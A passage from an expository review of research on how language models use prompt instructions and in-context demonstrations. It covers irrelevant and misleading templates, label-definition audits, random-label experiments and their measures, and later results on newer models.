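The researchers used prompt-based fine-tuning on ALBERT (235 million parameters), three sizes of T5 (770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion) and three versions of T0, which is T5 after instruction tuning on more than 60 datasets, none of them NLI. They trained the smaller models on 4 to 256 examples, using four different samples of examples, but had the resources to train the 11-billion-parameter models on only 16. GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) instead learned in context from 16 demonstrations, and they ran it only once per template. When they tested models with no examples, only the T0 models scored clearly above chance.

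### Irrelevant templates work as well as good ones

The table gives median accuracy on RTE in percent. An asterisk marks a category that Webson and Pavlick found significantly worse than the instructive one for that model.

| Model | Examples | Instructive | Moderately misleading | Extremely misleading | Irrelevant | Null |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 32 | 70.2 | 65.2* | 70.8 | 72.9 | 63.2* |
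| T0 (3B) | 32 | 75.5 | 74.9 | 72.6* | 76.0 | 69.7* |
| T5 (11B) | 16 | 66.8 | 59.6* | 59.9* | 64.3 | 55.6* |
| T0 (11B) | 16 | 79.4 | 79.4 | 74.0* | 79.1 | 69.9* |
| T0++ (11B) | 16 | 83.2 | 81.6* | 80.5 | 82.7 | 75.1* |
| GPT-3 (175B) | 16 | 65.3 | 65.0 | 61.7 | 61.0 | below 50* |

No model that had seen examples did significantly better with instructive templates than with irrelevant ones. ALBERT and T0 did about as well with a sentence about zoning law as with a proper question. Misleading templates hurt performance more often, but which ones hurt most depended on the model. ALBERT did worse when the misleading instruction was close to NLI, while T0 did worse when it was far from NLI.

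Webson and Pavlick write that each model did significantly better with instructive templates than with at least one of the two misleading categories. Their table of significance tests doesn't support this for the smallest T5, which shows no significant differences, or for GPT-3, where the only significant difference is between instructive and null templates. The GPT-3 results therefore show that some text around the two sentences helped, but not that its meaning mattered.

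The results don't show that the templates' meaning was irrelevant either. GPT-3's median was 4.3 points lower with irrelevant templates than with instructive ones, and a single run of 15 templates could easily miss a real difference of that size. The 3-billion-parameter T5 had a similar gap after 128 examples, 80.0% against 74.7%. Webson and Pavlick acknowledge that a non-significant result doesn't prove equality, and say their argument depends on the differences being very small, which they are for ALBERT and T0 but not for GPT-3 or the larger T5 models.

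The results are quite different without any examples. T0++, the version of T0 trained on the most datasets, averaged 82% with instructive templates and 58% with irrelevant ones, and it fell below 50% when the template asked whether the text was French. The study's most striking example isn't typical. T0++ scored 78% when the template asked whether the text was grammatically correct. RTE's sentences are all grammatical, so a model that followed this instruction would always answer "yes" and score 52.7%. T0++ scored just as well with this template as with "Are we justified in saying", but that was its worst of the ten instructive templates, and the grammar question was its best of the 15 misleading and irrelevant ones.

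T0++ was sensitive to its instructions at zero-shot, with a gap of nearly 25 points between instructive and irrelevant templates. After fine-tuning on only 16 examples, that gap almost disappeared. The examples were apparently enough to identify the task, so the instructions added little.

The irrelevant templates also contained clues. Webson and Pavlick had put the hypothesis in quotation marks with a question mark after it, as in the instructive templates. Removing this punctuation made ALBERT and T0 do much worse with irrelevant templates, but made no significant difference to either model with instructive ones. A quoted sentence with a question mark, followed by a choice between "yes" and "no", looks like a question about whether the sentence is true, whatever comes before it. Punctuation doesn't fully explain the results, though, because removing it from irrelevant templates made no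 difference for T5.

### Target words matter more than the question

Webson and Pavlick then kept the template fixed and changed the words the model had to produce. Besides "yes" and "no", they tried words with a similar meaning ("true" and "false", "agree" and "disagree"), arbitrary words ("cat" for entailment, "dog" for non-entailment) and the original words swapped ("no" for entailment, "yes" for non-entailment).

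With ALBERT's best instructive template and 32 examples, median accuracy was 22.2 points higher with "yes" and "no" than with the two words swapped. The medians of ALBERT's best and worst template categories were only about 10 points apart. Arbitrary words also slowed learning, and with many of them median accuracy was still around 60% or lower after 64 examples. The models also learned more slowly with "agree" and "disagree" than with "yes" and "no", although the pairs mean nearly the same thing here, and the gap didn't close until the models had 256 examples.

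Good target words could make up for a bad template. T0 learned much faster from "Does the paragraph start with 'the'?" with "yes" and "no" than from "Based on the previous passage, is it true that" with "cat" and "dog". Webson and Pavlick expect people to learn faster from the second prompt. They cite an experiment in which adults learned an arbitrary link between quantities and shapes with 60% accuracy after 18 trials, without verbal instructions.

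The target-word results are strong evidence of a semantic prior but weak evidence about whether the model understood the question, because the "cat" and "dog" prompt doesn't specify which animal stands for entailment. Even a model that understood the question perfectly would have to learn that from the examples. With "yes" and "no", the model has already learned the link in pretraining, as it had with "great" and "terrible" in Gao and colleagues' film-review task.

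### Why equal scores don't mean equal understanding

A model can have the same accuracy with two templates and still answer many items differently, because accuracy is an average over the test items. If it scores 75% with each template, its answers could be identical, or its mistakes could be on entirely different items, in which case its answers would differ on half of the test.

Identical answers also wouldn't show whether a model understood the instruction. Suppose it has learned from 32 examples that "yes" goes with entailment. It will answer "yes" to the sentences about the judge and the actor whether the instruction is a question about entailment or a remark about zoning. Given the entailment question, the model may have understood the question or relied only on the examples. Its answer is the same either way, so the score can't distinguish these possibilities.

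A test of whether a model follows an instruction therefore needs conflict items, on which following it and ignoring it lead to different answers. Irrelevant and null templates can't provide these because they contain no instruction to follow. Misleading templates can, so the grammar result shows that zero-shot T0++ wasn't simply judging grammar. After fine-tuning, even results from misleading templates are hard to interpret, because every training example is labelled for entailment. A model that follows a paraphrase instruction gets many of these examples wrong, so each update pushes it to ignore the instruction, which has become the correct response by the time of the test.

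### Three other explanations

Webson and Pavlick consider three ways to explain their results without concluding that models fail to understand instructions.

The models may be unable to do the task. A model that can't do NLI will score about the same with every template, even if it understands the instruction. This is a problem for most models at zero-shot, so Webson and Pavlick rely mainly on the results with examples, where accuracy is good. That answer is convincing for T0 and for ALBERT after a few dozen examples, but less so for GPT-3, whose median accuracy of 65% with instructive templates is only about 12 points above what it would get by always answering "yes".

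A more serious version of this objection is that the models never judge entailment and only use cues such as word overlap, so a question about entailment couldn't help them. Webson and Pavlick reply that ALBERT, after a few training examples from RTE, did reasonably well on HANS, a test set built to catch models that rely on such cues. It performed similarly with instructive and irrelevant templates, but worse with misleading ones, especially on non-entailed pairs where the hypothesis only reuses the premise's words. These preliminary results make it unlikely that ALBERT relied only on such cues, but a model could still use them for a large share of its answers.

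The models may also ignore the template, which would be a failure to comply rather than to understand. Webson and Pavlick answer that a model that ignored its template would perform equally well with all of them, whereas instructive and irrelevant templates generally worked better than misleading and null ones. Most of the models therefore didn't ignore the text completely. This doesn't show that they used it as an instruction, since ALBERT and T0 also responded to quotation marks. The smallest T5 showed no significant differences between templates, so it may have ignored them completely.

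Finally, using a spurious cue may take the models "less effort" than following the instruction. Webson and Pavlick take this idea from work by Lovering and colleagues and by Warstadt and colleagues on which features are easy for a model to extract. They reply that, within each random sample, all templates came with the same training examples and therefore the same spurious cues, so these cues can't explain why some templates worked better than others.

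That is correct, but the main finding is that instructive and irrelevant templates worked equally well, as they would if the model were learning an easy cue. If 32 examples are enough to teach the model a rule based on word overlap, it can learn that rule after a proper question or after a remark about zoning. The other templates could differ because the template changes which rule is easiest to learn. Webson and Pavlick similarly suggest that a prompt's meaning may affect a model's inductive biases even if the model doesn't use that meaning as a person would. This fits the later finding that a model is more likely to use a feature named in its fine-tuning prompt. Testing the idea on NLI would require results on conflict items for every template and model, but the preliminary HANS experiment covers only ALBERT.

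### People also cope with irrelevant instructions

Webson and Pavlick assumed, without testing it, that people would do badly with irrelevant instructions. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* They gave nearly the same templates to people recruited online and analysed the answers of 504 participants, each of whom saw only one test item, followed by a few control questions. For the misleading templates, they chose items on which the instructed task and NLI had opposite answers, so they could tell from each answer which task the person had done.

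People did well with irrelevant templates. When the prompt was a remark about how annoying inflections are, they scored 79% on NLI, and four instruction-tuned models scored between 67% and 83%. Without a useful instruction, people apparently treated "Is this true?" as the default question. Webson and colleagues therefore withdrew part of the earlier criticism, and now think the models' success with irrelevant prompts is more likely to be desirable behavior than a flaw.

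People and most of the models did respond differently to misleading instructions. When the template asked whether two texts had the same meaning, the participants judged sameness of meaning and so scored 0% on NLI. T0++ and GPT-4 scored 100% on NLI with this template, which means they ignored the question, while Flan-T5 and GPT-3.5 scored 60%. Across all misleading templates, T0++, Flan-T5 and, to a lesser extent, GPT-3.5 tended to do NLI regardless of the instruction. GPT-4 behaved more like the participants, although its results varied greatly between templates.

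A pilot study with eight students suggests why this difference can disappear once there are examples. The students answered 32 items and learned after each one whether their answer was correct for NLI. One student was given a paraphrase instruction but soon worked out that the second text only had to follow from the first. Another, told to judge grammar, was confused and did much worse, while a third with the same instruction eventually guessed the real task. People who understand an instruction may therefore drop it when the feedback contradicts it. The few-shot results from 2021 can't show that models differ from people in this respect. The zero-shot results with misleading instructions are better evidence, though only for models up to 2023.

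### When definitions and label names disagree

Social scientists use language models to sort texts into categories that they define in a codebook. A model that labels a rally correctly may have applied the codebook's definition or relied on what "rally" usually means. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, designed an audit to distinguish the two. They moved each definition to a different label, so that the definition of a rally might appear under "march". A model that follows the codebook should then label a rally "march", while one that relies on the usual meaning will still label it "rally".

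They used three datasets: news reports about protests in the United States, reports of political violence in Pakistan, and sentences from party manifestos. The main model was Mistral-7B, which has 7 billion parameters. For each dataset, they tried ten ways of reassigning the definitions, testing each on 1,000 documents with no demonstrations in the prompt.

| Dataset | Follows the definition | Keeps the original label | Another valid label | Invalid answer |
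|---|---|---|---|---|
| US protests | 10.75% | 55.80% | 32.35% | 1.10% |
| Violence in Pakistan | 12.87% | 20.93% | 65.34% | 0.86% |
| Party manifestos | 3.24% | 30.25% | 57.94% | 8.57% |

The protest codebook has eight labels, so a model choosing at random would match the reassigned definition 12.5% of the time. Mistral matched it slightly less often. On the other two datasets, its most common response was a label that neither the definition nor the original mapping supports. The conflicting codebook evidently disrupted the model's answers without giving it a new rule to follow.

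This audit has no human comparison. A human coder who found the definition of a rally under "march" might suspect a printing error and use the ordinary meaning. Mishra and colleagues present the reassignment as a stress test, not a realistic codebook, and it doesn't measure how well models handle small changes to a definition. But the prompt told the model to read the definitions carefully, and a researcher who gives a familiar word a technical meaning needs the model to do that.

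Fine-tuning made the models more accurate without making them follow the definitions. Mishra and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the human labels of each dataset and repeated the audit. In all six combinations of model and dataset, fine-tuning improved performance with the ordinary codebook, but it also raised agreement with the original label under a reassigned codebook, by between 4.6 and 29.4 percentage points. Agreement with the reassigned definition fell for both models on the protest data, showed no clear change in three other combinations, and rose only for Llama on the manifestos, by 2 points. This is to be expected, because the definition and the label's usual meaning always match in the training data, so training does not favor the definition.

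Training that separates label names from their definitions can teach a model to follow the definitions. In *Definition-Guided In-Context Learning for Zero-Shot Spoken Language Understanding*, Agrawal and Ganapathy (2026) fine-tuned models of about 8 to 13 billion parameters to classify speech. In one version, they replaced the label names with arbitrary symbols and changed the symbols' meanings from one training example to the next, so the model could find the right answer only by using the definitions in the prompt. When definitions later contradicted the labels' usual meanings, a model trained this way kept 68% of its performance, compared with 21% after ordinary instruction tuning. On new tasks with unfamiliar symbols, one of the models, Audio Flamingo 3, scored 0.66 instead of 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it did about as well as before with the original labels.

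### Most of the gain from retrieved examples comes from their labels

Annotators can also add demonstrations to the codebook. For each text to be labeled, Mishra and colleagues added the 8 to 20 most similar training texts to the prompt, along with their labels. They used a weighted F1 score, which combines how often the model's labels are right with how many of each category's texts it finds, and gives common categories more weight. On the test data, Mistral's score rose from 0.40 to 0.55 on the manifestos and from 0.55 to 0.77 on the violence reports, but barely changed on the protest reports. Randomly chosen demonstrations produced lower scores than the most similar ones in every comparison.

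To test whether these gains came from examples helping a model apply the definitions, the researchers removed the language model and gave each text the most common label among the same retrieved examples, a method called nearest-neighbour classification. This vote recovered about 75% of Mistral's gain on the manifestos and about 90% of its gain on the violence reports. When all the retrieved examples had the same label, the vote did at least as well as the language models. The models improved on the vote most when the examples' labels disagreed.

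Covering more categories didn't help. When Mishra and colleagues retrieved two examples for every category, the manifesto prompts contained 98 demonstrations instead of 8, but performance was worse. With the same number of examples, retrieving the most similar ones regardless of category worked better on both the manifestos and the violence reports. The most similar examples usually include many with one or two likely labels, so the model can often get the right answer by choosing the most common label.

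The demonstrations also strongly influenced which mapping the model used. When the researchers moved all the definitions to new labels but kept the old labels in the demonstrations, Mistral's score for the new mapping was between 0.02 and 0.03. It rose to between 0.49 and 0.70 when they also relabelled the demonstrations to match. The model could produce the new mapping, but it rarely did so when only the definitions changed.

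Definitions still had some effect. In another test, the researchers swapped only two labels in the demonstrations. Without a codebook, Llama-3.3-70B switched 71% of the manifesto answers that had used either label. With the original codebook in the prompt, it switched 9%. On the violence reports, the codebook reduced the switches much less, from 89% to 79%. The prompts with a codebook also differed in other ways, such as listing the available labels, so the definitions may not explain the whole reduction.

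### What has changed in newer and larger models

In the annotation audit, a larger model wasn't reliably better at following the definitions. Mishra and colleagues ran a smaller version of the audit on Llama-3.3-70B, using 200 documents and one reassignment per dataset. The model followed the new definition in 24.5% of cases on the protest and violence reports, but never on the manifestos. It kept the original label in 45 to 57% of cases. The audit tested no model above 70 billion parameters, and all the models it tested are well behind the current frontier.

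Size helps much more when the instruction is simple and openly contradicts the usual task. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, told models to choose a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, report the opposite of a text's sentiment, or double the answer to an arithmetic problem. For the items a model got right under normal instructions, they counted how often it still gave the normal answer when told not to. This avoids mistaking a model that can't do the task for one that follows the instruction.

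On a reading test for middle-school students, Qwen3.5 with 0.8 billion parameters gave the normal answer in 95.7% of these cases. The 27-billion-parameter version did so in 4.2%, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Most of the other datasets showed a similar trend. But on one arithmetic set, the largest model gave the normal answer more often than the 9-billion-parameter one, even though it solved 97% of the problems under normal instructions. Models between 4 and 9 billion parameters were the most sensitive to the wording of the instruction.

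Irrelevant prompts still work on recent models, at least after a search for good ones. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) had one model write prompts unrelated to a benchmark, banned words connected with the task, and kept improving the prompts that gave the highest accuracy. For Qwen3.5-27B, the best of these prompts averaged 73% over seven benchmarks, compared with 60% for the best standard prompting method and 68% for an automatic prompt optimiser that used information about the task. With the smallest Qwen model, the irrelevant prompts did slightly worse than asking it to think step by step.

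This challenges instruction-following less than it may appear to. A benchmark question usually makes the task clear by itself, so the prompt doesn't have to. The search also used labelled examples to choose among many candidates, an advantage the standard prompts didn't have. The winning prompts generally transferred poorly to other models and benchmarks. Prompts made mostly of gibberish matched the readable ones on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. But the prompt's meaning clearly mattered when the goal was to make Qwen3.5-27B always choose option A. Readable prompts about being first succeeded almost every time, while gibberish succeeded only 57% of the time.

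Explicit commands also worked much better on the largest model than on the smallest. When Batorski and colleagues told the models to always answer arithmetic problems with a prime number, the smallest Qwen model did so 13% of the time and the largest 66%. Irrelevant prompts optimised for the same purpose reached only about 15% with either model.

Tests on frontier models measure somewhat different behaviour. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) collects instructions that go against a model's training habits. In one example, Claude 4 Opus, using its reasoning mode, was told to describe the planning of a trip without lists or separate sections, but still divided its answer into sections. Models can also make the opposite mistake and follow a misleading prompt even when they can recognise that it is wrong. *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026) reports that five code models, including GPT-5.3 Codex and GLM-5,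 made more errors when the prompt contained a wrong diagnosis of a bug. When asked separately, the same models mostly recognised that the diagnosis was wrong.

The most careful paired test on frontier models concerns unstated constraints, not instructions, but it deals with the same problem of interpretation. Many chatbots advise people to walk to a car wash 50 metres away, although the car has to be there too. A model that answers "drive" may have noticed this, or it may just prefer the safer option. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, wrote 100 pairs of such questions, in which a small edit removes the constraint and reverses the right answer. They measured a model's selectivity as

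$$S = p(\text{cautious option} \mid \text{constraint present}) - p(\text{cautious option} \mid \text{constraint absent})$$

A model that ignores the constraint has a selectivity of 0, however accurate it is on the questions where the constraint applies. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the cautious option every time the constraint was present, but also 18% of the time when it was absent, for a selectivity of 0.82. GPT-5.4 scored 0.61, DeepSeek V4 Pro 0.88, and people 0.87. A prompt that raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 9 points on an earlier, unpaired set of constraint questions didn't improve its selectivity on the paired ones.

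## Demonstrations: what random labels show

For some models, a few examples can make up for an irrelevant instruction, so the examples must supply most of what these models need. To test whether a model learns from how the examples pair inputs with labels, Min and colleagues replaced the correct ("gold") labels with labels drawn at random. A classifier trained on random labels learns nothing useful, so a model that got its task from the pairings should have done badly.

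On average, the models lost only a few points. Later work found large losses on some tasks. The results differ partly because researchers use different methods to get answers from a model and score them.

### Direct and channel inference

A language model gives probabilities for text, so researchers need a rule for turning these into a label. The usual rule is direct inference. The prompt contains k demonstrations, each an input $x_i$ followed by its label $y_i$, and then the test input x. The answer is whichever label c in the label set C is the most probable continuation:

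$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{c \in C} P(c \mid x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_k, y_k, x)$$

Channel inference, which Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification*, applied to prompts, turns every pair around. Each label comes before its input, and the answer is the label that makes the test input most probable:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{c \in C} P(x \mid y_1, x_1, \ldots, y_k, x_k, c)$$

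Suppose the input is the film review "A three-hour cinema master class" and the labels are "It was great" and "It was terrible". Direct inference gives the model the review and compares the probabilities of the two labels. Channel inference gives the model each label in turn and compares the probabilities of the review. Bayes' rule connects the two:

$$P(c \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid c)\,P(c)}{P(x)}$$

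P(x) is the same for every label, and so is P(c) if all labels are equally likely beforehand. The label with the highest P(x | c) then also has the highest P(c | x). In practice the two methods can still disagree, because a language model's probabilities for two different prompts need not follow Bayes' rule.

With a small model, channel inference was far more stable than direct inference. Given 16 labelled film reviews, GPT-2 Large averaged 85.0% accuracy with channel inference over 20 runs with different examples and label texts, and its worst run reached 83.1%. With direct inference, it averaged 58.9%, and its worst run was close to chance.

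### A loss of a few points on average

Min and colleagues used both methods with six models: GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), MetaICL (GPT-2 Large with further training), GPT-J (6 billion), two fairseq models (6.7 and 13 billion) and GPT-3 (175 billion). They tested the models on 26 datasets, 16 for classification tasks such as sentiment, paraphrase, NLI and hate speech, and 10 for multiple-choice tasks.

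Each prompt had 16 demonstrations and very little template text. The researchers ran each test with five different samples of demonstrations, but they tested GPT-3 and the larger fairseq model on only six datasets with three samples. They scored multiple choice by accuracy and classification by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the classes so that a rare class counts as much as a common one.

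Replacing the gold labels with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 points for nearly all combinations of model and method. The average drop was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Models given demonstrations with random labels still generally did much better than models given no demonstrations.

Random labels could do little harm in some of these combinations. With direct inference, GPT-2 Large, GPT-J and the smaller fairseq model were no better than guessing on many classification datasets, even with correct labels. With channel inference, the larger fairseq model did better without demonstrations than with correctly labeled ones. Min and colleagues point this out and give these results less weight.

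Random labels are also uninformative rather than misleading, and with two classes about half are right by chance. In a harsher test on nine of the datasets, the researchers made every label wrong. MetaICL kept 92% of its gain from demonstrations in classification and all of it in multiple choice. GPT-J kept 97% of its gain in multiple choice. Its classification performance dropped by nearly 10% but was still better than with no demonstrations.

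Adding examples beyond the eighth made little difference, whether the labels were right or random. In ordinary training, by contrast, a model improves quickly as a dataset this small grows. Min and colleagues suggest that a large dataset is useful mainly for learning the mapping from inputs to labels, while a handful of examples is enough to show what the inputs and labels look like.

Part of the small loss came from changing the proportions of the labels rather than from how they were paired with inputs. Drawing labels uniformly gives each class an equal share, even if one class is rare in the dataset. Drawing random labels in the dataset's true proportions instead reduced the loss with channel inference from 1.9 to 1.3 points for MetaICL and from 5.0 to 3.5 for GPT-J.

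### What the other parts of a demonstration contribute

If the pairings add so little, something else must explain why demonstrations help. Min and colleagues distinguished four parts of a demonstration: the input-label mapping, the kind of text used as inputs, the set of labels, and the format, in which every input comes with a label. The table shows how they removed each part, using an example sentence from a financial news dataset. The sentence's correct label is "neutral".

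| Version | Input | Label | What it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold labels | Panostaja did not disclose the purchase price. | neutral | Nothing |
| Random labels | Panostaja did not disclose the purchase price. | negative | Mapping |
| Foreign inputs | Many accompanying marketing claims of cannabis products are often well-meaning. | negative | Mapping, kind of input |
| Random words | Panostaja did not disclose the purchase price. | wave | Mapping, label set |
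| Inputs only | Panostaja did not disclose the purchase price. | (none) | Mapping, label set, format |
| Labels only | (none) | neutral | Mapping, kind of input, format |

They ran these versions with MetaICL and GPT-J, using both inference methods. The foreign inputs were sentences of similar length from a collection of web news. Scores were 3 to 16 points lower with foreign inputs than with random labels on ordinary inputs in every combination except MetaICL with direct inference. In multiple choice, GPT-J with direct inference did worse with foreign inputs than with no demonstrations. The researchers think that familiar-looking inputs help because they make the task more like ordinary text prediction, where the preceding text usually resembles what comes next.

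Replacing the labels with random English words lowered performance by 5 to 16 points with direct inference. With channel inference, it lowered performance by at most 2 points and sometimes improved it. This makes sense because direct inference requires the model to produce a label, while in channel inference the label is already in the prompt and the model only has to predict the input.

Demonstrations with only inputs or only labels worked about as well as no demonstrations, or worse. But input-label pairs preserved most of the gain from demonstrations even when one half of each pair was useless. MetaICL with direct inference kept 95% of its gain in classification and 82% in multiple choice when sentences from outside the task's data were paired with random labels. With channel inference, real inputs paired with random words kept between 75% and 87%. Repeated pairs of inputs and labels apparently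 lead the model to continue the pattern after the test input.

In another experiment, the researchers used the test input as the input of every demonstration and gave each copy a random label. This version had the right kind of text, labels from the right set and nominally the right format, yet it did worse than most of the others. The researchers think the repeated sentence looks like a separator between labels.

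With the same models and data, the label set contributed up to 16 points under one inference method and almost nothing under the other. How much each part of a demonstration contributes therefore depends on what the model has to predict.

### Why meta-training may make the mapping matter less

MetaICL lost the least from random labels, which is odd given its purpose. Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *MetaICL*, trained GPT-2 Large specifically to learn from demonstrations. Each training step picks a task at random and draws k + 1 examples from it. The model receives the first k examples with their labels, followed by the input of the last one, and training raises the probability of the missing label:

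$$\max \; \log P(y_{k+1} \mid x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_k, y_k, x_{k+1})$$

The channel version swaps inputs and labels, so the model learns to predict the last input. The researchers used 142 datasets and tested only on tasks left out of training. In one of their main comparisons, meta-training raised the average score on new tasks from 38.2 to 43.3 with direct inference and from 43.1 to 49.1 with channel inference. GPT-J, about eight times larger, scored 48.6 with channel inference and no meta-training.

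The MetaICL paper described its method as teaching a model to recover a task's meaning from its examples. In the random-label experiments a year later, though, MetaICL lost only 0.1 to 0.9 points. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated text also made almost no difference with direct inference, nor did replacing the labels with random words with channel inference.

Min and colleagues hypothesise that meta-training teaches a model to use the simpler parts of the demonstrations, such as the format, and ignore harder ones, such as the mapping from inputs to labels. They also think a model can more easily use the kind of text it has to produce than the kind it only reads, which would explain why MetaICL depends on the label set in direct inference and on the inputs in channel inference.

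This is plausible because the training datasets in *MetaICL* keep their original label words. If the prompt contains film reviews and the words "positive" and "negative", a model can label the last review by its sentiment without checking how the earlier reviews were labelled. This rule works on nearly every such task, so, as in the logistic regression, little error remains from which the model could learn to use the pairings of reviews and labels. Training with changing symbols, as Agrawal and Ganapathy did, prevents the model from relying on this easier rule.

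Min and colleagues did not test their hypothesis, which rests on a single meta-trained model. Retraining that model with shuffled label meanings and repeating the random-label test would check the hypothesis directly.

### Two measures of how much labels matter

Min and colleagues acknowledge that results vary across the datasets they average. Random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points on the financial news data, and a few hate speech datasets also had sizeable gaps. They expect their result to hold only for tasks whose mapping the model already learned in pretraining, and they did not test tasks with free-form answers.

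Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, argue that results differ too much between datasets to be summarized by an average. They tested GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX on 17 classification datasets, mainly with direct inference, and scored them mainly by accuracy. They also proposed two measures.

The first is sensitivity. The researchers built prompts in which 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the labels were correct and fitted a straight line to the results:

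$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s$$

Here y is the accuracy, s is the share of correct labels, and the slope β₁ is the sensitivity. A sensitivity of 0.3 means that accuracy falls by 0.3 points for each percentage point of labels that become wrong. The average over all datasets was as high as 0.309, and at that slope, going from all correct labels to all wrong ones lowers accuracy by about 31 points. With two classes, random labels are about half right, so the same slope predicts a loss of about 15 points.

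The Ground-truth Label Effect Ratio (GLER) compares the loss from random labels with the total gain from demonstrations:

$$\text{GLER} = \frac{y_{\text{gold}} - y_{\text{random}}}{y_{\text{gold}} - y_{\text{none}}}$$

Yoo and colleagues set negative ratios to 0 and ratios above 1 to 1. Suppose a model scores 70 with gold labels, 66 with random labels and 50 with no demonstrations. Demonstrations with gold labels add 20 points, and the score drops by 4 when the labels are random, so correct labels account for a fifth of the gain and the ratio is 0.2. If the model instead scores 64 with no demonstrations, the gain is only 6 points. The same 4-point drop is then two thirds of the gain, and the ratio is 0.67.

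### Where the averages mislead

The table gives GPT-J's accuracy in percent on six of the datasets. The last two columns apply the two definitions to the average accuracies that Yoo and colleagues report.

| Dataset | No examples | Gold | Random | All wrong | Sensitivity | GLER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 75.5 | 90.3 | 53.6 | 49.4 | 0.38 | 1 |
| Question types (TREC) | 21.6 | 49.2 | 28.1 | 17.9 | 0.32 | 0.77 |
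| Financial news | 29.6 | 71.0 | 20.2 | 18.3 | 0.55 | 1 |
| Entailment (RTE) | 52.7 | 53.7 | 51.1 | 44.6 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Medical question pairs | 49.5 | 50.9 | 50.4 | 44.9 | 0.06 | 0.40 |
| Hate speech | 89.5 | 80.5 | 64.0 | 14.0 | 0.72 | 0 |

On the film reviews and the financial news, demonstrations with random labels were worse than no demonstrations. These results contradict the idea that labels barely matter, at least for GPT-J with direct inference. Min and colleagues did not use the film review or question type datasets.

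Neither the labels nor the demonstrations seem important on RTE and the medical questions. GPT-J scored barely above chance on both with gold labels, so random labels could hardly lower its scores. Across their datasets, Yoo and colleagues found that when sensitivity was below 0.1, the model usually couldn't do the task. RTE was also one of the five classification datasets in Min and colleagues' more detailed experiments. RTE's GLER of 1 means little, since it comes from dividing a difference of 2.7 points by a gain of 1.

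Sensitivity is highest for hate speech, where Yoo and colleagues report a maximum of 0.815, somewhat above the slope of GPT-J's averages. This is poor evidence that the model learned to recognise hate speech from the pairings. About 89% of the test items have the same label, and a model that always gives that label gets 89.5% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 47.2. GPT-J got exactly these scores with no demonstrations. With gold labels, its macro-F1 was 47.9, so it had learned almost nothing about telling the classes apart.

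The wrong labels changed how often the model gave each answer. If most demonstrations are harmless posts and every label is wrong, most labels in the prompt are something other than "harmless", and the model's answers shift towards those labels. Yoo and colleagues also shuffled the gold labels among the demonstrations, which keeps the proportions the same. Accuracy was 87.7%, higher than with the gold labels in their original places. Shuffling leaves many labels correct when most are identical, so this isn't a clean test of the mapping from posts to labels, but the result fits the same explanation.

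Yoo and colleagues recognised the problem and repeated the test on imbalanced datasets with equal numbers of demonstrations from each class. Sensitivity fell but still averaged 0.189 for GPT-NeoX and 0.308 for GPT-J. Together with the results on film reviews and question types, these results are better evidence for their claim than the 0.815 figure.

The scoring explains part of the disagreement with Min and colleagues. On the hate speech data, random labels lowered GPT-J's accuracy by 16 points but its macro-F1 by only 4. The inference method matters too, because channel inference lowered sensitivity on average. More detailed templates also lowered it, as did calibration, a correction for a model's general preference for some labels. More demonstrations raised sensitivity. In a comparison of models up to GPT-3, sensitivity also tended to rise with model size up to about 6 billion parameters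 and then levelled off.

### Similar examples and newer models

Both groups chose their demonstrations at random. In practice, people often retrieve the examples most similar to each test input, and labels then matter much more. *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (Margatina, Schick and colleagues, 2023) compared ways of choosing 16 demonstrations for 15 models from the GPT and OPT families. Similar examples worked best by a wide margin. In classification, GPT-2 (124 million parameters) did better on average with similar examples than GPT-NeoX (20 billion) did with random ones.

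When Margatina and colleagues gave the similar examples random labels, performance fell sharply on almost every dataset they checked, though RTE was again an exception. This suggests that the method generally still needs someone to label the examples.

A likely reason is that random labels destroy the signal behind the nearest-neighbour vote that Mishra and colleagues used. The model is certainly using the labels here, but it may be copying them from similar texts without working out a general rule.

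Newer open models can copy in this way. In *Seeing the Unseen*, Wu, Guo and Mi (2026) asked models to detect advertising for illegal goods and services. In one experiment, they hid an exact copy of the test input, with its correct label, among unrelated demonstrations. Mistral, Llama and Phi-3-small remained almost perfect even with 128 examples in the prompt. Qwen got worse as the number of examples grew.

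The same study repeated one of Min and colleagues' format experiments and found that Mistral did worse with 32 unlabelled examples than with none. With the unlabelled examples, it misclassified harmless posts as illegal 42% of the time, compared with 8% when the examples had labels. Even a single label can matter. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) tested models on NLI with one demonstration, and most did best when that demonstration was an entailment.

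In models that process sound, the effect of shuffling the answers varied by task. In *When Demonstrations Fail*, Piao, Liao and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-Omni and Phi-4-Multimodal up to eight recordings with their answers and no description of the task. They then shuffled the answers, so that each recording came with the answer to another. Both models still followed the output format and recognized speakers' emotions about as well as before. Only Qwen2.5-Omni got worse at recognizing speakers' gender, and only with larger numbers of examples. Both models got noticeably worse at transcription.

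Emotion has only four possible answers here and gender two, so the labels alone show the model its options. A transcript depends on the words in the recording, so demonstrations that pair recordings with the wrong transcripts no longer show that the task is transcription. This matters because Min and colleagues had guessed that correct outputs might be unnecessary for free-form tasks too.

Piao and colleagues also blocked the models' access to either the recordings or the answers in the demonstrations. Without the answers, accuracy on emotion and gender fell to nearly zero, well below guessing, so the models were probably no longer giving valid labels. Without the recordings, accuracy usually fell much less. But correct demonstrations hadn't reliably improved emotion recognition, so, as with RTE, a small loss from shuffled labels is hard to interpret.

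### Wrong reasoning steps

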